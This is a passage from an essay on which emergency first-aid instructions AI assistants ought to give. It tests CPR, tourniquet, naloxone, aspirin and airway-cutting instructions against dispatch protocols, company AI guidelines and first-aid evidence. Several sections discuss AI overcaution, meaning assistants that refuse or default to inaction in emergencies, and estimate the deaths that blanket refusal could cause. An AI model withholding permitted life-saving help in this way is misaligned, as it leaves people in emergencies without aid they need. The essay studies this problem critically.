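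Another part of the document applies more widely. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm" among its headings. Neither users nor outside developers could override that rule, so an airline's chatbot built on an OpenAI model should not have ignored the collapsed father either.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, one of which is minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the section containing the most basic commitments unchanged, so the promise about safety-critical information probably still stands. An August update had added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). In an emergency, the user needs to know whether the assistant can call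 an ambulance.

Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app are mainly a list of outputs to avoid. They rule out, for example, medical information that conflicts with scientific or medical consensus and could cause serious harm. Google does not appear to have published an equivalent of Anthropic's rule on emergencies. A Gemini answer that gave a dangerous method of CPR would break the guidelines, but one that declined to help would not clearly break them.

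### How far may the instructions go?

None of the three companies has published anything like a dispatcher's script, listing what an assistant may and must not tell people to do in each emergency. Anthropic's constitution does not define "basic safety information", which could mean telling someone to move away from a fire, or could include where to put their hands for chest compressions.

Where no operator has restricted Claude, the constitution favours giving more help. Askell and colleagues list giving poor answers to medical questions "out of excessive caution" as a fault, and write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'". They generally prefer to rely on the model's judgement, and accept that this makes its behaviour less predictable than fixed rules would. They also say Anthropic may issue more specific guidelines on where to draw the line on medical advice. Anthropic's help page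 for users, *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, directs people with medical emergencies or active injuries to emergency services or the nearest emergency room, but it doesn't specify what Claude should say to someone who has already called and is waiting.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's document were more restrictive about what to say when someone was in imminent danger. OpenAI allowed general safety advice and encouraged the model to urge users to involve professionals, but told it to avoid advice that could directly contribute to physical harm if wrong. Read literally, this rule would exclude much of a dispatcher's script, including chest compressions and tourniquets, though OpenAI probably did not mean to forbid CPR instructions. OpenAI also told models to "default to inaction" when two of its highest-level rules conflicted. Inaction is usually the safe choice under those rules because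 most of them are prohibitions, but it is usually the worst choice in a cardiac arrest.

The 2026 revision changed some of the model's default behaviour, so the exact 2025 wording may no longer apply. Mowshowitz judged the two versions similar overall, though he thought the new one put less emphasis on preventing physical harm when explaining the purpose of the highest-level rules.

OpenAI also has general rules on medical advice. The 2025 Model Spec told models to provide information without giving "regulated advice", although developers could change that default. Its usage policies, updated on 29 October 2025, prohibit using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. After rumours that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions, OpenAI said its behaviour had not changed, as The Decoder's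 *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports. The usage policies should not prevent an assistant from explaining chest compressions, because doing so doesn't require a medical licence. They could be more of an obstacle to advising a particular patient to take aspirin, which MPDS dispatchers may do only with their medical director's approval.

The companies also differ on whether minors may use their assistants. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or older, while OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) set out separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. A teenager may be the only other person in the house when a parent collapses. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that minors might use Claude anyway, and its emergency rule makes no exception for them.

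## Which emergency instructions an AI assistant should give

An AI assistant should give most of the instructions that dispatchers give, with a few extra conditions. No dispatch body or AI company appears to have published a general rule for choosing among them, but the reasons that recur in dispatch protocols are enough to build one. Those protocols are meant for trained dispatchers who have already sent an ambulance, so the rule needs some adjustment for an assistant.

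### Five questions and three answers

Dispatch practice suggests five questions to ask about any instruction.

- Is waiting for professional help likely to cause death or lasting harm? This was ILCOR's reason for strongly recommending CPR instructions on very weak evidence.
- Can an untrained person recognise the condition? MPDS dispatchers act on reports of spurting blood, but they do not offer aspirin for pain above the navel.
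- If the person is wrong, is the harm limited? White and colleagues answered this for chest compressions by following up patients who had not needed them.
- Can an untrained person do it from words alone? The IAED tried its tourniquet script on volunteers to find out.
- Would it delay the emergency call or a better action? This is why dispatchers get CPR started before they ask about a defibrillator.

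The rescuer's own safety comes before all five, as it does in Los Angeles County's scripts.

These questions come from the sources, but the combined test and the three answers below are inferences. Nobody has studied whether an assistant that followed the test would save more lives.

An assistant can give some instructions to anyone who reports the emergency. It can give others only after checking something further, such as whether the patient is allergic to a drug or whether a second person can help. It can withhold an instruction when a mistake could kill or maim and nothing the user could report would make the attempt safe enough. If waiting does little harm, the user can usually leave the task to the ambulance crew.

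The test is a rough version of the action threshold. The first question is about the benefit of acting, the second about the probability that the patient has the condition, and the third about the harm of a mistake. The last two are about how well the instruction is performed and when, since poor performance or timing reduces the benefit. A very good answer to one question can therefore make up for a poor answer to another.

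Adding a sixth question, whether good trials support the instruction, would leave an assistant with little to offer except the number to call. The American Heart Association (2024), in first-aid guidelines written with the American Red Cross, makes 179 recommendations. None has the highest level of evidence behind it, and 78 rest on expert opinion alone.

When an AI assistant declines to explain one action, it should tell the user the best action that remains, because the user still needs something to do. Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026), in *HandsOnAid*, trained a small first-aid model that runs offline on a phone, and tested it on 41 questions. In one version, the model checked its own answers and replaced any it rated unsafe with a fixed message. The message told the user to stop the person from moving, check that they were still awake and breathing, and not let them eat, drink or take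 medicine. The average score was 2.32 out of 5 with this check and 2.34 without it. The fixed message could score at most 2, and it would be useless to someone bleeding to death.

### The test applied to six instructions

The judgements in this table are inferences from the medical evidence.

| Instruction | Is waiting dangerous? | Can the user recognise the need? | Is the harm of a mistake limited? | Can words alone teach it? | Does it delay something better? | Answer |
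|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressions for an unresponsive adult | Yes | Usually | Yes, for most patients | Yes, imperfectly | No | Instruct |
| Direct pressure on a wound | If bleeding is heavy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Instruct |
| Tourniquet on a spurting limb | Yes | Usually | For a few hours | Often, with live coaching | It can interrupt pressure | Instruct under conditions |
| Naloxone spray | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | It can delay CPR | Instruct under conditions |
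| Aspirin for chest pain | Sometimes | Poorly | Usually | Yes | It can delay the call | Instruct under conditions |
| Cutting an airway open | Yes | No | No | No evidence | Yes | Withhold |

Before giving instructions for chest compressions, the assistant has to establish that the adult is unresponsive and not breathing normally. Unresponsiveness alone is too weak a sign: in Orpet's study, only 3.6% of unconscious patients who seemed to be breathing normally were in cardiac arrest. The American Heart Association considers it reasonable to roll such patients onto their side if they are uninjured, but warns that rescuers are slower to notice when someone in this position stops breathing. The assistant should therefore keep asking about the patient's breathing. After a drowning or an overdose, CPR instructions should include rescue breaths.

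An AI assistant can tell a bystander to press directly on a bleeding wound with almost no conditions. The main exception is a wound with an object stuck in it. Salvi and colleagues include pressing on the object or removing it among twelve errors serious enough to fail an otherwise good answer.

Tourniquet instructions are harder to give, because the user has to decide when pressure has failed. In *Catastrophic Hemorrhage*, Scott, Clawson and Patterson (2023) answered a Texas dispatch supervisor who asked when to go straight to a tourniquet, and each stressed something different. Patterson called the decision subjective and advised starting with pressure if there was any doubt. Scott wanted dispatchers to find out what caused the injury, since a power saw or a boat propeller makes catastrophic bleeding more likely, and not to hesitate to use a tourniquet for a severely bleeding amputation.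 Clawson said that if pressure isn't working, the caller is probably not pushing hard enough or over a wide enough area.

Clawson's advice is useful the first time, but an assistant that kept repeating it could let the patient die. One question in *HandsOnAid* was about a forearm wound still bleeding after ten minutes of firm pressure. The trained model told the user to press for another 10 to 20 minutes, and then repeat this. A reasonable compromise is to tell the user to press harder while someone else finds a tourniquet, and to apply the tourniquet if blood is still flowing when it is ready. The user should apply it only if the wound is on a limb, pressure has failed or plainly cannot work, and they can tighten the band until the bleeding stops.

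The conditions for naloxone mostly concern the order of steps. The American Heart Association considers the drug unlikely to harm someone whose breathing is failing for another reason, and says that a person who is breathing normally does not need it. The assistant can therefore suggest naloxone spray on a modest suspicion of opioids, as long as the patient is unresponsive and not breathing normally. If the user is alone, the assistant should tell them to use a spray within reach and then return to CPR, but should not send them to look for one.

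### Aspirin

The instruction to take aspirin for chest pain needs the most conditions of the six, because the benefit of taking it before the ambulance arrives is uncertain. The American Heart Association cites two observational studies of 2,122 heart attack patients, in which those who received aspirin early (a median of 1.6 hours after the pain began) survived more often than those who received it late (a median of 3.5 hours). If the ambulance crew carries aspirin and arrives in ten minutes, the instruction gets aspirin to the patient only ten minutes sooner, so its effect should be much smaller than in the studies.

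Most people with chest pain also don't have the condition that aspirin treats. According to *Early or First Aid Administration Versus Late or In-hospital Administration of Aspirin*, a review for ILCOR, 13% to 24% of American emergency department visits for chest pain are due to acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. If the same were true of users who took aspirin for chest pain on an assistant's advice, roughly three to seven would take it unnecessarily for each one who needed it.

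This is tolerable because one dose rarely does much harm. *Self-administration of aspirin for acute chest pain* describes the potential harm as often negligible, but the evidence as scarce. The worrying exception is a tear in the aorta, where aspirin might increase bleeding and deaths during surgery. A user cannot reliably tell such a tear from a heart attack.

In a weak recommendation, the American Heart Association says first-aiders may encourage an alert adult to chew aspirin unless the person is allergic or a health professional has advised against it. If there is any uncertainty, it considers it reasonable to wait for the ambulance. Once the user has called for help, an assistant could use much the same rule, adding MPDS's exclusion for internal bleeding. Unlike an MPDS centre, a developer has no medical director to approve this instruction, but it could appoint a doctor to take responsibility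 for the wording.

This kind of screening is practical, though not in every case. In *Aspirin administration by emergency medical dispatchers*, dispatchers at three centres completed the questions in 69.8% of 44,141 cases. The study did not measure whether patients lived longer.

Each further question takes time, so script writers sometimes leave out a relevant one. In *Chest Pain Pregnancy and Aspirin*, Patterson explains why dispatchers do not ask women with chest pain whether they are pregnant, even though they stop the aspirin instructions if the caller mentions a pregnancy. A single dose is very unlikely to cause complications, and a woman in the early weeks, when aspirin might matter, may not know she is pregnant. An assistant could likewise act on whatever the user volunteers, but ask only questions that users can answer reliably and that are likely to change the advice.

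### Cutting an airway open

Films sometimes show a bystander saving a choking person by cutting into the neck and inserting the barrel of a pen. JournalFeed's *Bystander Cric With a Ballpoint Pen* reviews an experiment in which ten people tried this on cadavers. Eight succeeded, although three of them made a different opening from the one intended. The procedure took 243 seconds on average, which is about as long as the brain can go without oxygen before damage begins. A real patient would already have been choking for some time before it started. With only ten participants, the true success rate could be as low as 44%.

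The researchers wanted CPR courses to teach the technique. JournalFeed disagreed, pointing out that cadavers don't bleed and that an untrained bystander would probably be too slow to save anyone. It preferred good CPR and proven treatments for choking. The technique is a clear example of an action that requires specialised training, which first-aid guidelines already exclude.

An assistant should withhold the instruction and coach the user through the treatments for choking, then CPR if the person becomes unresponsive. The one serious argument for giving the instruction is that if back blows, thrusts and CPR have all failed and no ambulance is coming, the patient will die, so even a poor chance seems better than none. But the user cannot be sure that this point has come. A terrified relative could think someone is beyond help when they have fainted, or when their throat is swollen but still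 letting in some air. The user might also give up on back blows after two weak attempts because the assistant had mentioned a knife. A doctor on a video call could reasonably decide to give the instruction, and would be responsible for that decision.

### How an assistant differs from a dispatcher

An ambulance is usually on its way by the time a dispatcher gives instructions, but an AI assistant may be unable to send one. The assistant should therefore be more cautious about instructions that are safe only if a crew will soon take over, such as applying a tourniquet, which can destroy the limb after some hours, or giving naloxone, which can wear off. It should tell the user to call emergency services first and check that they have. It should give instructions for chest compressions without waiting for that confirmation, since anyone with a mobile phone can call on speaker while doing them.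 The American Heart Association recognises that someone with no phone signal and nobody else to help may have to control severe bleeding before going for help.

Once a dispatcher answers, the assistant should normally stop giving instructions. Hearing two slightly different sets of steps could easily confuse the user, and the dispatcher knows the local protocol and when the ambulance is likely to arrive. The assistant could still translate, or resume its instructions if the call drops.

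An assistant also cannot confirm that the emergency is real. The user may be a student, a novelist or just curious. This hardly matters for CPR, because if 99 of every 100 people who asked were pretending, those 99 would not compress anyone's chest, and the remaining patient would get help. Demanding proof would only delay help for that patient. The lack of confirmation is a stronger reason for caution when the action itself is dangerous, because someone could invent an emergency to get the instructions, or try them out on another person.

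People who are certain of an emergency will probably call an ambulance, and those who ask an assistant may be less sure. The share of the people they ask about who are in cardiac arrest could therefore be lower than the 55% in White's study. But even a quarter of that share, about 14%, would be above the 6% threshold for compressions, so the instruction would still be justified. The margin for aspirin is much smaller.

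An assistant could give the same wrong instruction to a very large number of users. Dispatch scripts have the same weakness, since more than 3,000 centres used MPDS when the IAED removed the tourniquet ban. The researchers interviewed in *ChatCPR* say that an AI system can be retrained instantly to correct a mistake, whereas the last major version of MPDS took more than seven years. But somebody has to notice the mistake first. A dispatch service can compare its recordings with ambulance and hospital records, but an assistant's developer usually doesn't learn what happened to the patient.

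This should make a developer stricter about instructions whose harm appears later, such as a bleed the day after taking aspirin. It doesn't justify refusing to give instructions in general, because an assistant repeats a refusal just as widely. Suppose 100,000 people a year ask an assistant for help with someone in cardiac arrest and have nobody else to coach them. If coaching would have raised survival by 2 percentage points, refusing them all would result in 2,000 more deaths a year.

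Video could loosen the limit by improving recognition and technique. An assistant that could see the patient might notice gasping, misplaced hands, or blood still running below a tourniquet. *Real-Time Assessment of Bystander Situation Awareness in Drone-Assisted First Aid* (2025) proposes an AI model to judge how well a bystander understands the situation, using a simulated overdose where a drone has delivered supplies. It suggests that AI could also check the position of defibrillator pads and make sure the scene is safe before a shock. These uses are sensible, but proposing them doesn't show that AI can do them reliably in a dark room with a shaking phone. A lone user also has to put the phone down to give CPR, and the camera may then show only the ceiling. For now, an assistant should use video to correct a user's technique, but not to justify giving riskier instructions.

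When the assistant is the only help available, which instruction it should give depends on how the benefit and harm change over time. A person bleeding heavily on a remote farm needs a tourniquet even more than someone in a city does, but is also more likely to lose the limb.

### Caution can also kill

The tourniquet ban is the best objection to a cautious test. For years, experts withheld the instruction to use a tourniquet because they feared a harm that had become less likely, and some patients may have bled to death as a result. A company worried about lawsuits could easily make the same mistake with many more instructions.

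The objection is right that developers should count omissions as harm. Salvi and colleagues do this in their marking scheme. An answer can score at most 1 if it offers only continued pressure on a limb after pressure has clearly failed, and at most 2 if its only instruction is to call the emergency services. Their trained model's failure on the forearm question resembled the old ban, but it probably happened because only five of the 4,441 answers used to train the model mentioned a tourniquet.

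Graders can also misjudge what a chatbot's answer is missing. *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses* classifies some omissions as dangerous actions. One, telling people to use a defibrillator without telling anyone to start CPR, is plainly dangerous. Another is advising CPR for a person with chest pain without a pulse check. But the American Heart Association considers pulse checks unreliable in first aid, so the chatbot should have told an untrained user to check responsiveness and breathing instead.

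The history of the ban is a reason for developers to review their own prohibitions regularly, though it does not show that every prohibition is too strict. A rule against trusting an assistant to judge bleeding by video may be out of date within ten years, while the reason for withholding aspirin from a patient with an allergy will still hold.

### Far from an ambulance

People in remote places have more to gain from acting, and the usual advice was not written for them. The American Heart Association assumes easy access to an ambulance service, and says its recommendations may need to change in rural and wilderness settings. For example, the case for taking aspirin immediately is stronger if the person would otherwise wait three hours for it.

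A longer wait does not always justify doing more, though. *Standardizing Tourniquet Reassessment and Conversion Across TCCC Tiers* (2026), a proposed change to American guidelines for battlefield care, reports that soldiers in the Russo-Ukrainian War often used unnecessary tourniquets, and that long evacuations led to more patients suffering damage from loss of blood supply. A working group therefore considered whether all service members should learn to reassess a tourniquet and replace it with another way of controlling the bleeding, and developed a timed procedure.

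That conflicts with the ordinary first-aid rule, which is never to remove a tourniquet before reaching professional care. An assistant should keep to the ordinary rule when help is near. For a user many hours from a hospital, it needs different instructions, and ideally a doctor should decide whether to loosen the tourniquet. Soldiers have practised the procedure, so what they can do is a poor guide to what a frightened hiker could do with only the assistant's instructions.

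*AI is already in the theatre of war* makes the most relevant published proposal for such cases. A chatbot at the scene would collect the facts in a fixed order, give steps linked to a protocol, list what is uncertain, and state when to seek more help. A specialist elsewhere would then review the chatbot's summary and take responsibility for further recommendations. The proposal is for medical teams in war zones, but the same division of work would suit a ship or an isolated farm. Users could get instructions from the specialist that the assistant should not give by itself. This would help little with choking or severe bleeding, because the patient could die before a specialist had read the summary.

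Without a connection, the user has only whatever model fits on the phone, so the people with the fewest alternatives may have the weakest assistant. The best version of Salvi and colleagues' on-phone model scored 2.51 out of 5, and they say it is not ready for emergency use. A basic version took about 15 seconds to produce a complete answer on a type of phone that was four years old, which is quick enough to be useful if the answer is right. Until such models improve, phone makers could do more good by storing a few reviewed scripts on every device.

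### Fixed scripts or generated text

A broader objection is that an assistant should read out approved scripts in every emergency instead of generating answers. Generated answers sometimes contain steps that no script would include. In *Evaluating large language models for myocardial infarction public health education*, all three models tested added first aid for other emergencies to their advice on heart attacks, including the Heimlich manoeuvre, adrenaline injectors and immobilising an injured spine. A user who tried to follow all of it could delay calling an ambulance.

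Scripts can cause problems too, as when the mandatory tourniquet warning angered the caller whose patient had a cut eyebrow. The HandsOnAid paper notes that the American Red Cross already offers an app with offline instructions, but the app covers only some topics and the user must find the right page. An assistant can understand a badly worded question, answer a follow-up such as "what if he's wearing a coat?", and keep encouraging someone who is crying.

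The best arrangement is probably for doctors to approve the wording of the physical steps, doses, exclusions and prohibitions, and for the assistant to deliver that wording unchanged. The assistant would generate the rest of the conversation, including the questions that lead to the right script. This would keep it from introducing errors into the approved wording, but it could still choose the wrong script.

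*HandsOnAid* tested a version of its program that looked up the most similar question and answer in its training data before replying. Four answers improved by 1.25 to 1.75 points and four others got worse by 0.75 to 1 point, depending largely on whether the example it found followed the guidelines. The obvious next test is to have the program look up approved dispatch scripts instead, but nobody has run it yet.

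The assistant would also have to know which country the user is in. Salvi and colleagues used Australian and New Zealand guidelines, and so treated abdominal thrusts for choking as a dangerous error at any age. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2025) recommends them for adults and children, alternating with back blows. For snakebites, the Australian guidelines call for a pressure bandage, while the American ones classify it as potentially harmful, partly because most venomous snakes in North America damage tissue around the bite. Following either country's advice on choking would not be reckless, but following the wrong country's advice on snakebites could injure the patient.

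### More freedom for a better instructor

ChatCPR gave more of the CPR steps than dispatchers did on recorded calls. One could argue that an AI system that outscores dispatchers should have as much freedom to give instructions as they have, or perhaps more.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for CPR. If a system reliably states the steps, there is little reason to limit it to "call an ambulance" when the user has already called one and is waiting. The ChatCPR team suggests voice coaching from the phone's own assistant, which would be most valuable where dispatchers do not give CPR instructions or calls go unanswered.

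The researchers want the system to have less independence than its scores might suggest. UC San Diego quotes one of them, Christopher Horvat, describing AI instruction as a complement to human responders, not a replacement. They also want safeguards, a link to existing 911 systems and continued human oversight, which is sensible because no bystander has yet followed the system's instructions.

The scores don't support giving riskier instructions. Listing the steps of CPR completely is a different skill from judging over the phone whether a wound needs a tourniquet, and none of the twelve recorded calls included that decision. The scores also don't make an airway operation any easier for a bystander to perform.

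Dispatchers gained permission to give new instructions one at a time. Darata describes the aspirin instructions as the forerunner of the MPDS scripts for naloxone and adrenaline, which followed eight years later. AI developers could also add one instruction at a time, and they need not take eight years, since they can run simulations with many volunteers and release a change to a small group of users first. A system would qualify to use the tourniquet script once it had coached untrained volunteers to stop simulated bleeding as often as dispatchers do and had rarely recommended a tourniquet for a minor cut. The next instruction would need a separate test.
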